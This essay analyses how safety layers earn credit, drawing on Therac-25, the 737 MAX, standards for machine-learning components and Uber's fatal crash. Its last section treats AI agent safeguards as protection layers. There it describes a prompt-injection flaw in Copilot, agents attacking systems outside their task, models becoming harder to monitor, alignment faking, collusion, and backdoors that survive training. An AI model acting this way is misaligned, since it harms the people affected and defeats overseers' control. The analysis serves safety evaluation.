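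AECL's first remedy was to tell hospitals to remove the key that moved the cursor up the screen and tape over its contact. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) found this inadequate and declared the machine defective in May 1986. The January 1987 overdose in Yakima, Washington, came from a different mistake, so correcting the fault found at Tyler would not have prevented it. A counter in the program returned to zero on every 256th pass, and the program then skipped a check on the turntable. The plan that the FDA eventually accepted added hardware, including a circuit to cut off the beam after one excessive pulse and an independent check on the turntable's position.

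The best evidence for the interlocks comes from the Therac-20, which had the same software fault as the machine in Tyler. At the University of Chicago, students training on a Therac-20 made unusual entries that blew fuses and tripped its breakers. Nobody received an overdose, because the hardware shut the machine off. The fault had probably been there for years, and people had treated it as a nuisance.

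AECL relied on its software to prevent overdoses, so it treated the software as a safety control without formally crediting it. Because the analysis left out software errors, nobody had to show that the software was good enough. The interlocks weren't credited either, which made them easy to remove. Under IEC 62304, good interlocks could justify a lower safety class for the software. AECL removed the interlocks without setting stricter requirements for the software.

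### 737 MAX: a fault rated "major"

The Boeing 737 MAX has larger engines than the model before it, which tend to push its nose up in some manoeuvres. Boeing added a software function, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), to push the nose back down by moving the stabiliser, the horizontal surface at the tail. MCAS acted when a sensor showed a high angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air. The aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time.

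A Lion Air 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia on 29 October 2018, and an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed near Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019. The two crashes killed 346 people. On both flights, one sensor gave a falsely high reading and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down.

Boeing had considered this kind of failure and rated an uncommanded activation in normal flight as "major", according to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019). A major failure makes the aircraft harder to control or adds to the crew's work. The two higher grades are "hazardous" and "catastrophic". The usual limits are one major failure per 100,000 flight hours and one catastrophic failure per billion, and no single fault may cause a catastrophic failure.

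The lower grade depended on Boeing's assumption that pilots would notice the movement at once, counter it with the controls and, if it continued, follow the standard procedure for a runaway stabiliser. *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (JATR, 2019), a report by an international panel of regulators, found that the design allowed pilots four seconds, one to recognise the problem and three to react. MCAS would move the stabiliser a little over one degree in that time, at 0.27 degrees a second, and a pilot could easily overcome that.

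The rating made the single sensor acceptable. AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy* quotes Indonesia's accident investigators, who concluded that relying on one sensor met every certification requirement because the assumptions about pilots were wrong and the review of what else would happen in the cockpit was incomplete.

Boeing also took credit for the low probability of being in a particular flight condition. For a case that it rated "hazardous", the limit was one in ten million. Boeing multiplied the chance of a system failure by 0.001, the assumed chance of flying in a certain range of speeds and manoeuvres, so the system itself had to meet a limit of only one in 10,000. The panel said that the guidance behind the 0.001 was for choosing flight tests, and that using it this way was not standard practice. The factor works like the conditional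 modifiers in a chemical plant's analysis, which lower the calculated risk without any equipment.

### Four seconds and a simulator

The four seconds came from federal guidance for test pilots, who know which fault is coming and how to respond. JATR found no studies to support the figure and several that contradicted it. In one NASA study, airline pilots took substantially longer even with events they expected. Designers of process plants often want operators to have about 20 minutes to respond to an alarm. The two figures aren't directly comparable because pilots already have their hands on the controls, but the difference shows how little time Boeing allowed for confusion.

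Boeing tested its assumption in a simulator by making the stabiliser move as MCAS would. It did not simulate a failed sensor, so the test pilots faced one clear symptom. The crews of the real flights also faced a control column shaking to warn of a stall, and alerts that their airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. One false sensor reading caused all of this. In a protection layer analysis, the pilots would not count as an independent safeguard, because the false reading that started the accident also weakened their ability to stop it.

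Three crews are known to have faced the fault, two of them on consecutive flights of the Lion Air aircraft. The first Lion Air crew let several activations happen, then switched off the stabiliser motor and landed safely. The second countered more than 20 activations before losing control. The Ethiopian crew used the cutoff switches, but the aircraft was already badly out of trim, and the flight data suggest that the motor was later switched on again. The NTSB found that none of the three responses matched Boeing's assumptions. The first crew's success, which some people have taken as proof that the procedure worked, shows that pilots could save the aircraft, but not that an analyst could count on them to do so.

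A House of Representatives committee found that in 2012 a Boeing test pilot had taken more than 10 seconds to respond to a false activation and considered the result potentially catastrophic (Fortune, 2020). CBS News reports that six internal documents recorded the finding over several years, but Boeing did not tell the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which did not require it to. A Boeing employee also questioned the use of a single sensor.

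MCAS also changed during development. Boeing first designed it for high speeds, then decided in March 2016 to revise it for low speeds. Boeing then had pilots reassess the hazards in a simulator and left the hazard ratings unchanged. The FAA's staff received the information in pieces. The panel thought that complete information would probably have led the staff to ask for a special review, which might have revealed that the stabiliser could overpower the pilots' other means of raising or lowering the nose.

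Boeing had also bypassed an older safeguard. Satcom Guru (2019), a commentator's site, explains that on earlier Boeing aircraft, pulling back on the control column was enough to stop a runaway stabiliser. That cutoff did not stop MCAS, so pilots also had to use a trim switch within the same few seconds. This made the credited response harder, but Boeing still assumed that pilots would manage it.

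The credited safeguard was therefore the pilot, who had a response time but no measured probability of failure. For MCAS, the second sensor was ordinary equipment, not a credited safeguard. The alert that the two sensors disagreed worked only if the airline had bought an optional display. Business Jet Traveler reports from the Indonesian findings that pilots' manuals and training did not cover MCAS, so many pilots couldn't have prepared for the fault.

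### How the FAA had MCAS changed

The FAA (2020) allowed the aircraft back into service only after Boeing changed the software. MCAS now compares both sensors and does not act on a false reading from one. It can act only once each time the angle of attack rises too high, and it always leaves the pilots enough control to hold the nose up. Comparing two sensors can't reveal which one is wrong, but MCAS can stay off when they disagree because Boeing had rated its loss as a minor failure.

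The review also found a very unlikely computer fault that could move the stabiliser, which pilots would have had to catch in time. Boeing added a runtime monitor that compares the aircraft's two flight control computers and stops wrong commands. The FAA newly required that, after any foreseeable failure of the stabiliser system, safe flight must not depend on how quickly the crew carries out an emergency procedure. Pilots still have the procedure and now train for it, but the safety argument no longer relies on their speed.

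## Machine learning in vehicles, machines and plants

A factory robot arm can kill someone who walks into its path, so owners often surround it with a light barrier that stops the arm when a person breaks the beam. A camera with a neural network could be more selective, stopping the arm for a person but not for a falling box. The network is a learned component, meaning engineers train it on example images instead of writing its rules. Safety standards have long allowed light barriers as credited controls but rarely allow such networks.

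*AI at work* (2021) reports that an international guide to trustworthy AI, published in 2020, simply referred engineers to classic devices such as light barriers for safety-critical functions. The first detailed guide to crediting a learned component was ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report. The Bureau of Indian Standards reproduces it in *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024). The technical report notes that mature safety standards do not cover AI, and that some forbid it.

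### Why learned components rarely earn credit

Under safety standards, designers should write down what a function must do and then check each requirement. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017) explains, for example, that car makers choose their methods from lists in ISO 26262 that become more demanding as the integrity level rises. A neural network has no such written requirements, because its training images take their place. If none of those images shows a kneeling person, a reviewer has no document that states whether the network should recognise one.

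Engineers also can't add safety measures to a neural network one at a time. In ordinary software, they try to keep measures separate so that they can test each one alone. But retraining a network with pictures of kneeling people can change how it responds to everybody else, so the earlier tests no longer prove much. Measuring how much of the code the tests run doesn't help either, because a typical network runs the same calculations on every image.

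A learned component can become unsafe even if its program stays the same. TR 5469 calls one cause data drift, in which the inputs no longer resemble the training data, for example because the season has changed or someone has fitted a new sensor. Another is concept drift, in which the right answer for the same input changes. For example, if a network judges how close a person may safely come to a machine and the owner makes the machine run faster, the images look the same but the old safe distance is too short.

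Rare cases are the hardest to cover. Suppose the factory's network finds the person in all 3,000 test images. If the images were representative, this result would support a claim of one miss in a thousand. But suppose the person is kneeling in one real encounter in a hundred, no test image shows this, and the network always misses it. The true failure rate is about one in a hundred, ten times the claimed figure. Testing more images of standing people would make the claim look stronger without correcting it.

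There is still a good argument for crediting some learned components, because refusing all credit could leave some hazards with no automatic protection. A light barrier can protect people around a fixed machine but not around a car, and no conventional program recognises pedestrians as well as a trained network does. TR 5469 therefore tries to establish what extra evidence would be enough to justify credit.

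### Usage levels and technology classes

TR 5469 sorts each use of AI in two ways. One is the usage level, which describes how close the AI is to the safety function. The table adds an invented example for the robot arm, which has both a light barrier and a camera.

| Level | Role of the AI | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Works in the safety system and can make its decisions | A network stops the arm when it detects a person |
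| A2 | Works in the safety system but can't make its decisions | A network looks for signs of wear in the light barrier |
| B1 | Helps to develop a safety function that can decide automatically | A network works out the stopping rule that engineers install |
| B2 | Helps with development, with no automated decisions | A network suggests test cases |
| C | Is outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly | A network slows the arm when people approach, so the barrier acts less often |
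| D | Is outside the safety function and cannot affect it | A network on a separate computer sorts finished parts |

The technology class describes how well engineers can verify the AI. AI in class I meets existing safety standards, as a simple formula with hand-chosen parameters might. AI in class II meets them only in part, but known methods can supply the missing evidence. For class III, no known methods are enough. One product can span several classes. The code libraries that run a neural network may be class I, while the network itself is more likely to be class II or III.

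At levels A1 to C, engineers can use class I under the existing standards and class II with additional requirements, but TR 5469 offers no accepted route for class III. For these levels, it also assumes that the component has stopped learning before going into use. At level D, the existing standards are enough for any class, and the component may keep learning in operation.

Separation makes this leniency reasonable, because a network that can't affect the light barrier can't disable it. But it also means a company that can't verify its network can comply only by showing that the network belongs at level D.

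### Monitors, limits and votes

TR 5469 describes three ways to build a safer system around a learned component. In the first, a runtime monitor hands control to a conventional backup when it detects a sign of trouble, such as inputs unlike the training data, outputs beyond a limit, or unusual activity inside the network. The monitor can't rely on the network's own confidence alone, because image classifiers often give wrong answers with high confidence.

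The monitor may also be a learned component, in which case TR 5469 says designers should justify its independence. The examples in TR 5469 include a simpler network trained partly on the outputs of the network it monitors. Such a monitor could easily share the first network's blind spots. If the first network never learned to recognise kneeling people, for example, its outputs contain little information about them.

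The second method lets the AI act only within fixed limits, sometimes called a safety cage. The limits have to be tight enough to protect people, but if they are too tight, the AI ends up doing whatever the limiter would have done and the owner gains nothing from it.

The third method has several networks vote. TR 5469 recommends making the networks different, with separate teams, training data, labelling rules and hardware, and suggests using simulation to demonstrate that they have no common-cause failures. Simulation is weak evidence for such a strong claim, because a long test can easily miss shared failures in reliable programs, as Butler and Finelli showed, and a simulator normally contains only the situations that somebody thought to include.

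A human supervisor is another possible safeguard, but can also add risk. In one of the guide's examples, an automated car slows down for black ice. The driver doesn't know about the ice, can't see why the car has slowed, and takes over.

In *From bits to atoms*, Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recommend that robots have hardware safeguards that block unsafe commands, and checks on whether a planned action is physically safe. They point out that an instruction with no harmful words can still lead a robot to do something dangerous. A limit on the force of a robot's arm applies regardless of the instruction.

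### The next standards

TR 5469 is guidance and sets no requirements, so a company cannot be certified against it. ISO and IEC are preparing a successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440. The German standards body DIN lists Part 1 as requirements in *Artificial intelligence*, and the plan is for Part 2 to give guidance and Part 3 to give examples. The comment period on the committee draft of Part 3 closed on 11 April 2026, according to the Serbian standards body ISS's page *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*.

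The third edition of IEC 61508, the general standard for automatic safety systems, will depend on that successor. A clause in a draft from BSI, the British standards body, applies the standard to class I software, and to class II software only together with the extra requirements in TS 22440. The clause doesn't mention class III.

National committees received the first committee draft in autumn 2022 (Ladkin, 2022, *IEC 61508 Committee Draft of Edition 3 published*). Part 2 of the new edition reached the final-draft stage on 29 May 2026, according to the Albanian standards body, DPS (*Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems*). The 61508 Association, an industry group, expects the edition in early 2027 (*Standards Development*). If the edition comes out before TS 22440, engineers will have a rule for class II software that depends on an unfinished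 document.

Car makers already have their own specification, ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024). In March 2026, ISO registered a further project on general requirements, which DPS's *Road Vehicles — AI Safety* lists as a preliminary work item.

### A hydrogen leak on a ship

*Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin, October 2026) shows how these categories work in a real design problem. It considers a ship taking on compressed hydrogen from the shore. Hydrogen can burn once it makes up 4 per cent of the air. If it leaks into the enclosed space around the ship's tank connections and the sensors there detect that level, an emergency shutdown system closes the valves. The system uses conventional logic with no AI.

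A shutdown is expensive and disruptive, so the researchers want to warn operators before one becomes necessary. Detailed physical simulations take hours, and a leak develops in seconds. Their AI forecasts the spread of the gas within seconds, in two steps:

1. Seven small neural networks each estimate the size of the leak from the first ten seconds of readings, and the system averages their answers.
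2. A statistical model called a Gaussian process uses that estimate to predict the hydrogen concentration throughout the space, with a range of uncertainty.

If the forecast approaches 4 per cent, the display recommends a step such as slowing the transfer or turning on ventilation. The operator decides whether to take it. If the sensor readings reach 4 per cent, the shutdown system acts regardless of the forecast.

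The data came from 32 tests in a simple channel 5.8 metres long. Ten were computer simulations, six of which closely repeated physical experiments. On four tests held back from training, the concentration forecast was wrong by an average of 1.8 percentage points when the model received the true leak rate, and by 2.5 points when it used the networks' estimate. The sensors are accurate to one point, so Flehmig and colleagues consider the forecasts close to the best the sensors allow.

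That is impressive for so little data, but 2.5 points is a large error when the alarm level is 4 per cent. The ranges meant to contain 95 per cent of readings contained 99 per cent, which is cautious, but they were about 13 points wide on average. They may be narrower near the alarm level, but if they aren't, an operator will often see a range that includes both harmless and flammable concentrations.

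The forecasts are also least accurate for large leaks, when they matter most. The training data included few large leaks, and the networks severely underestimated those above one gram a second. The display could therefore recommend normal monitoring for too long during a large leak. The design includes a filter for faulty sensor data and a monitor for unfamiliar situations, but the researchers have not yet built either in detail. They describe the whole system as a proof of concept.

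Their main defence is that the shutdown system meets its required integrity level without the AI. This is the right way to assign credit, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose a dangerous leak happens once in ten years and the shutdown fails on one demand in a hundred. A leak would then go uncontrolled once in 1,000 years. If the AI helps operators stop nine leaks in ten before the shutdown has to act, the rate falls to once in 10,000 years. If the AI stops working, the rate returns to once in 1,000 years, which the owner had already accepted.

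But suppose the owner uses the AI's success to justify a cheaper shutdown system that fails on one demand in ten. The calculated frequency is still once in 1,000 years, but only while the AI and the operators perform as assumed. Without them, it is once in 100 years. The safety argument now relies on the AI, even if it is still documented as advisory. The AI and the shutdown system also use the same sensors, so a protection layer analyst should not multiply their failure probabilities.

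Flehmig and colleagues put their AI at level D, reasoning that it is separate from the shutdown system and only gives advice. TR 5469 left the choice to them and their reading is reasonable, but level C seems a better fit. The guide's example of level C is an AI technique that changes how often a safety system has to act, and this AI exists to make shutdowns less frequent. Level D gives the owner fewer duties. A class II model at level C needs additional evidence and must stop learning before use, and neither requirement applies at level D. The researchers mention the freedom to update the model in operation as an advantage.

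### The emergency braking that Uber switched off

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo controlled by Uber's experimental driving system hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board reconstructed the crash in a 2019 report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*.

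Uber's system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, when the car was travelling at about 44 miles an hour (70 kilometres an hour). It classified her in turn as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle. Each time the label changed, the software discarded its record of her movement, so it did not predict that she would cross the car's path. Its designers had not accounted for pedestrians who walk into the road where there is no crossing.

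The system detected the danger 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed it to wait one second before any emergency response, because false alarms might otherwise have made the car brake or swerve violently. It began to slow the car 0.2 seconds before the impact, which happened at 39 miles an hour. By a rough calculation, hard braking without the delay would have cut the impact speed to about 25 miles an hour or less.

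The Volvo came with its own automatic emergency braking, but Uber disabled this whenever its own system was driving. Uber gave investigators two reasons. Its radars used the same frequencies as Volvo's, so each could have misread the other's signals. And Volvo had not designed the brake unit to choose between commands from the two systems.

Both were real engineering problems, but Uber solved them by removing the independent layer. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the crash with its braking active, varying how Herzberg might have moved. The car avoided her in 17 of them and hit her at less than 10 miles an hour in the other three. Volvo was testing its own product, but the simulated impact speeds are so far below the actual 39 miles an hour that moderate errors would not change the conclusion.

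With the factory braking off, the remaining safeguard was the person in the driver's seat, whom Uber employed to watch the road and take over, but she was looking at her phone. The investigators named her inattention as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision among the contributing factors. A few months earlier, Uber had cut the number of people in each test car from two to one. It was relying on an administrative control and had little in place to counter the boredom of watching a system that usually works.

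After the crash, Uber moved its radars to a different frequency and gave Volvo's braking priority, so that both systems could run at the same time. Both original obstacles therefore had engineering solutions, though we can't tell from the crash how much time or money they would have taken beforehand. Uber also removed the one-second delay.

### Separate collision avoidance in robotaxis

Some robotaxi companies build in a second layer from the start. Waymo's safety reports describe a backup collision avoidance system that monitors the road immediately ahead of and behind the car and can slow or stop the car if the main system fails to respond. Zoox, which Amazon owns, describes a collision avoidance system that runs separately from its main driving software and checks the planned path for obstacles. Mobileye, a supplier of driving systems, develops one subsystem that uses only cameras and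 another that uses radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light.

Mobileye's argument for this design depends on the two subsystems failing independently. If they do, engineers can test each to a modest standard and claim a very low failure rate for the pair. Using different sensors helps, because glare that blinds a camera doesn't affect radar. But heavy rain can degrade several kinds of sensor, and the same scenes may be hard for both subsystems, which is the problem Eckhardt and Lee described.

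The companies' public descriptions do not give a probability of failure on demand for the backup layers, so an outsider cannot tell whether a backup would be credited with a tenfold reduction in risk or would count only as useful equipment.

Regulations mostly leave the choice of design to the company. A 2024 US rule requires automatic emergency braking on nearly all new cars from September 2029. It specifies how well the car must brake in tests, but not whether the braking must be separate from the driving software. The EU's 2022 regulation on fully automated vehicles requires makers to show how the vehicle will remain safe after a failure, but it does not require a separate collision avoidance system either. Designers are therefore free to find better arrangements, but a company could also repeat Uber's choice if it persuaded the authorities that its own system was good enough.

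### What counts as a safety component in EU law

The EU's AI Act of 2024 imposes its heavier duties partly according to whether an AI system is a "safety component". As adopted, the Act defines this as a component that performs a safety function for a product or AI system, or whose failure endangers people's health and safety, or property. AI used as a safety component in a regulated product is "high-risk" if the product law requires an outside body to assess it. The maker must then manage its risks, control the quality of its training data, keep records and provide for human oversight, among other duties.

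The Act also lists high-risk uses, including safety components in road traffic and in supplies of water, gas, heating and electricity. Cars themselves come under separate vehicle approval rules, and the Act affects them mainly through future changes to those rules.

Amendments that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). The delay gives standards bodies time to finish the technical rules, but it also lets companies sell products in the meantime without meeting duties that would otherwise have applied.

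Machines have their own law, the Machinery Regulation of 2023, which applies from 20 January 2027. It defines a safety component as a part, including software, that a maker sells separately to perform a safety function. A part qualifies only if its failure would endanger people and the machine can run without it. A light barrier fits this definition well, because a robot arm can move without one.

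For many machines, the maker may assess its own product. The regulation instead requires an independent body to examine safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches", and similar systems built into a machine. The rule clearly covers a network that keeps learning in the factory. A maker might argue that it doesn't cover a network whose parameters are fixed before sale, although most of the difficulties described in TR 5469 affect fixed networks too.

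### When a maker calls a part merely helpful

The maker of the camera for the robot arm can save a good deal of work by calling it a productivity aid. The maker may then avoid the independent assessment and the AI Act's high-risk duties, and can class the camera as level C or D instead of A1. The productivity label may be accurate. If the light barrier still protects everyone, the camera only prevents needless stops, and heavy duties would discourage a useful product.

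Problems start when people depend on the helpful part. The factory owner might notice that the camera always slows the arm in time and move the light barrier closer to save floor space. If a person could then reach the arm before it stops from full speed, the camera has become part of the protection, even though its label and software are the same.

EU law limits the use of convenient labels. Under the second half of the AI Act's definition, a part can be a safety component because its failure endangers people, even if its maker gave it no safety function. A product's intended purpose under the Act also depends partly on its instructions and advertising, so a maker can't easily advertise a camera as protecting workers and tell the regulator that it only improves output. A company that changes the purpose of someone else's AI so that it becomes high-risk takes on the maker's duties. Under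 new EU product liability rules, which cover products sold from 9 December 2026, an injured person can claim for damage from defective software whatever its safety class.

These limits work mainly after a regulator or a court gets involved. A reviewer can act earlier by asking the maker to repeat its risk assessment twice, once with the learned part switched off and once with it giving the most harmful output it can produce. The camera passes the first test if the light barrier is far enough from the arm that the arm can stop from full speed before a person reaches it. In the second test, the maker must assess what happens if the camera signals the arm to speed up as somebody approaches. The hydrogen display passes the first test easily if the shutdown system meets its target alone. For the second, the researchers would have to show what operators do when the screen shows hydrogen falling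 during a large leak, and whether any of them would delay pressing the manual shutdown button.

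## The safeguards around AI models, tested as protection layers

The maker of a safety camera can work out the worst things the camera could do to a robot arm. It is much harder to work out the worst things an AI agent could do, because an agent is a language model that can use tools such as a web browser or a command line. Developers use several safeguards with these agents so that one may work if another fails. But many safeguards depend on the model or on each other, and developers seldom commit to a failure rate for any of them.

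### From training to account checks

Training is the safeguard closest to the model. A developer first trains a model on a huge body of text, then trains it further to refuse harmful requests and stay within the limits of its task. In the usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate the model's answers, and training adjusts the model to give more answers like the ones they prefer. Developers call a model "aligned" if it behaves as they intend.

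Classifiers are separate programs that scan requests before they reach the model, or answers before they reach the user, and block the ones that look dangerous. A monitor examines what an agent does over a longer stretch of work, and often its "chain of thought", the reasoning text the model produces before it acts.

Other safeguards restrict what an agent can reach. A sandbox is a virtual computer with few or no connections to anything else. Permission limits determine which files, accounts and tools the agent may use, and some actions need a person's approval. Developers also check accounts and reserve the riskiest functions for people they have vetted. For example, OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, and *Path to Astra* initially limits the model's advanced cybersecurity functions to a group of testers.

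*Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) sorts such controls by the stage of an agent's work. Input filters apply when the agent takes in information, permission gates and sandboxes apply when it acts, and tamper-evident logs apply throughout. Controls at different stages can still fail for the same reason.

### The same safeguard in different accidents

A protection layer analyst assesses one accident sequence at a time, and the sequence determines what can count as a safeguard. If a user asks a model to help attack a company's computers, the accident starts outside the model, so training the model to refuse is a safeguard against it.

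Now suppose that an agent breaks into another company's computers to finish an ordinary task, though nobody asked for an attack. The accident starts because the training failed, so an analyst can't credit the training with stopping it, just as an operator whose mistake starts an accident gets no credit for catching it. Better training still helps because it lowers F, the frequency of the initiating event in the protection layer formula, but it leaves every P unchanged.

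An outsider can also hijack an agent by hiding instructions in something the agent reads. Qi and colleagues cite a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, since patched, through which a specially written email could expose confidential data without the user doing anything. Account checks don't stop such an attack because the user is legitimate, and human approval can only help if the software requests it.

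Even with the malicious user, multiplying failure rates can mislead. Suppose people send 1,000 dangerous requests a year, the model wrongly answers one in a hundred, and a classifier misses one in a hundred. If the two fail independently, one harmful answer gets through every ten years. But a request in unusual wording may get past both. If the classifier misses a fifth of the requests that the model wrongly answers, two harmful answers get through every year, 20 times as many. A developer can measure that share by testing the classifier on requests the model has wrongly answered, instead of on a general sample.

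### Seven safeguards under the tests

The table applies the process industry's tests to each safeguard, including independence, measurable reliability and control over access.

| Safeguard | What it can stop | What it shares | How to measure its failures | Who can switch it off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Harmful answers and some unauthorised actions | Everything, because it is part of the model | Send harmful requests, including disguised ones | Anyone who can retrain the model |
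| Classifiers | Requests and answers of kinds that somebody foresaw | Often the developer's own examples of harm | Count the known harmful cases that get through | The developer |
| Monitor | Harm that develops slowly enough for a response | The model's reasoning text, and often a related model | Stage misbehaviour and count the misses | The developer |
| Network isolation | Actions that need an outside connection | Services and passwords common to many sandboxes | Have testers or other models try to get out | Network staff, or an intruder with their rights |
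| Permission limits | Use of files, accounts or tools beyond the task | Login systems, which the isolation may also use | Attempt forbidden actions | Administrators, and sometimes the user |
| Human approval | Single actions that somebody must confirm | The model's description of the action | Plant harmful actions among ordinary ones | Usually the user |
| Account checks | Misuse by people who fail the vetting | Login details, which can leak | Submit false applications | The developer |

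Isolation is an engineered control, and it comes closest to an independent protection layer because no text the model produces can restore a missing connection. However, few useful agents can work without any connections, and each connection allowed is a possible way out for the model.

Independence is the hardest requirement for the monitor to meet. The model that does the work also produces the reasoning text that the monitor examines, so the two in effect share a sensor. AI News' *OpenAI uses GPT-5.4 to monitor AI agents, revealing misalignment risks* reports that OpenAI has used GPT-5.4 to monitor its own coding agents, and those agents could inspect safeguards on the company's internal systems. Two models from one developer may well also share blind spots, for the same reasons that separately written programs do.

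If a monitor only raises an alarm and a person has to decide whether to stop the agent, the protection is an administrative control, like the alarm on a petrol tank.

The process industry's way of stating reliability also fits these safeguards badly. A trip may go years without a demand, so its owner can work with a probability of failure per demand. Agents can make thousands of demands in a day. If a sandbox fails on one attempt in 1,000 and 20,000 agents each make one attempt, about 20 will get out. Unlike rising petrol, an agent can also try again in a different way and pass on whatever worked. A failure rate from past tests may therefore be out of date as soon as one agent finds a gap.

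### What developers have measured

After an incident in July 2026, OpenAI built a test of how often a model attacks computers outside its task during a cybersecurity evaluation. OpenAI reported that, in preliminary experiments, the rate could fall by a factor of more than 100 when the model ran with the instructions and surrounding software of a commercial product.

Much of the hundredfold reduction may come from written instructions that tell the model to stay within bounds, and these work only if the model follows them. A model whose training had failed badly enough might ignore the instructions as well. An analyst should therefore treat the reduction as a lower frequency of initiating events and shouldn't credit the instructions as a separate layer, even though the reduction is as large as one expected from a level 2 trip.

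OpenAI also tested "auto-review", in which a second model examines actions that need extra permissions, then blocks them or asks the user. It would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each recorded run OpenAI tested. This is encouraging, but "most" is too imprecise to give a failure rate, and the result covers only one incident.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI takes this as one sign of better alignment, which its other tests also suggest. However, the overview also reports that Astra is harder to monitor than Sol. If each model misbehaved 100 times, and the reviewers' software caught 80 cases with Sol but only 40 with Astra, the flags would halve with no improvement in behaviour. To rule this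 out, OpenAI would need to check a sample of unflagged tasks by some other method.

OpenAI also checks new models against the jailbreaks (tricks for getting past a refusal) that it found in earlier tests. This shows that old gaps remain closed, but gives much less evidence about tricks that nobody has tried.

### Whether training methods share their failures

Developers often combine several training methods. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025), two researchers at German universities, ask whether these count as several protections. They start from arithmetic much like the process industry's. Ten methods that each fail one time in ten would all fail together once in ten billion times if their failures were independent. If they always failed together, they would do so one time in ten, which is worse than a single method that fails one time in a hundred.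 The beta-factor model gives a result in between. If only 5 per cent of each method's failures were shared by all ten, they would fail together one time in 200, or 50 million times as often as independence predicts.

Dung and Mai did not run experiments. They chose seven methods and seven conditions under which a method might fail, and argued from existing research about which conditions threaten which methods. The conditions are:

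- the method costs so much, in money or performance, that developers skip it;
- AI abilities become extreme or improve in a sudden jump;
- a model starts pretending to be aligned early in its training;
- several models collude;
- training on one narrow bad habit makes the model misbehave broadly;
- judging an answer is not much easier than producing it;
- good behaviour in training does not carry over to new situations.

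Their summary table leads to these totals.

| Method | How it works | Conditions that threaten it |
|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | People rate the model's answers | 5 |
| AI feedback | A model rates answers against written principles | 6 |
| Weak-to-strong training | A weaker supervisor trains a stronger model | 6 |
| Debate | Two models argue before a human judge | 5, with 1 unclear |
| Representation engineering | Engineers alter patterns inside the model that go with concepts such as honesty | 2 |
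| Scientist AI | Developers build a model that explains and predicts but pursues no goals | 1, with 2 unclear |
| Iterated amplification | A person splits hard tasks among weaker models, whose combined work trains a stronger one | 2 |

The first three methods are the cheapest to adopt, but five conditions threaten all three, so a developer who uses them together has little more protection against those conditions than a single layer would give. Debate and representation engineering complement each other better, because only the last condition clearly threatens both. Dung and Mai therefore recommend research on combining them, though they acknowledge that debate may not work in practice.

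These results are rough. Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory, and its text and table disagree in places. For instance, iterated amplification is free of the risks from deception and collusion according to the table, but may be prone to both according to the text. The high cost of a method also differs from the other conditions because it explains why a developer might never install a safeguard, not why an installed one would fail.

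A larger problem is that the paper puts no number on "threatens". Two methods that are both vulnerable to deception can still fail on different occasions, as can two switches that are both vulnerable to corrosion. The paper therefore shows where shared failures are plausible, but not how common they are. It does cite a 2024 experiment by Hubinger and colleagues in which several standard training methods together failed to remove a hidden behaviour from a model. This is direct evidence of a shared failure, but only for one kind of fault.

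Dung and Mai also leave out monitoring, testing before release and outside controls, which they consider promising because these differ so much from training. Their analysis mainly concerns the first row of the safeguards table. If it is broadly right, adding another of the usual training methods will improve safety less than adding a safeguard outside the model.

### What the companies' frameworks commit them to

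A plant owner has to show that the credited layers reduce the risk to a target. The nearest equivalent at AI companies is the frontier safety framework, a public policy on how the company will manage catastrophic risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria that draw on practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The researchers worked at SaferAI, an organisation that rates AI companies' risk management.

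Scores ran from 8 per cent for Cohere to 34 per cent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 per cent. No company proved that its safeguards were good enough to meet its own thresholds. Six companies shared the best score for such proof on safeguards against misuse, 25 per cent. Some of them promised to stress-test their safeguards or to evaluate the model again with the safeguards in place, but neither step shows in advance that the safeguards will be sufficient.

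Part of the difficulty is that the companies had hardly any measurable thresholds to meet. None set a limit such as "fewer than 1 per cent of jailbreaks succeed" or expressed the risk it would accept as a combination of probability and severity. Without a target, nobody can calculate how reliable a safeguard must be or complete a protection layer analysis.

Only OpenAI and G42, an Abu Dhabi technology company, described a process for external verification of their safeguards against misuse, and both left it optional. Protection against a model that escapes human control was the weakest area, with a median score of 6 per cent.

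Stelling and colleagues also found clauses at OpenAI and Anthropic that let each company judge its safeguards partly by what its competitors do. Anthropic wrote in its framework that it might lower its required safeguards if another developer had reached the same dangerous capabilities without equivalent ones, because its own contribution to the risk would then be small. In nuclear engineering terms, this is reclassification without any change to the hazard. The argument has some merit when a dangerous model is already available to everyone, but several companies reasoning this way could lower their standards in turn, each citing the others.

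The scores reflect only what companies wrote, and a company may do more or less than it promises. The researchers checked mainly whether a commitment was present, giving less weight to its quality, and they acknowledge that scoring involves judgement. They also note that AI risk management is young compared with the industries from which the scoring criteria were drawn. That is a weaker excuse for the gap between companies, since a company that adopted the best practice found anywhere among the twelve would have scored 54 per cent, three times the median.

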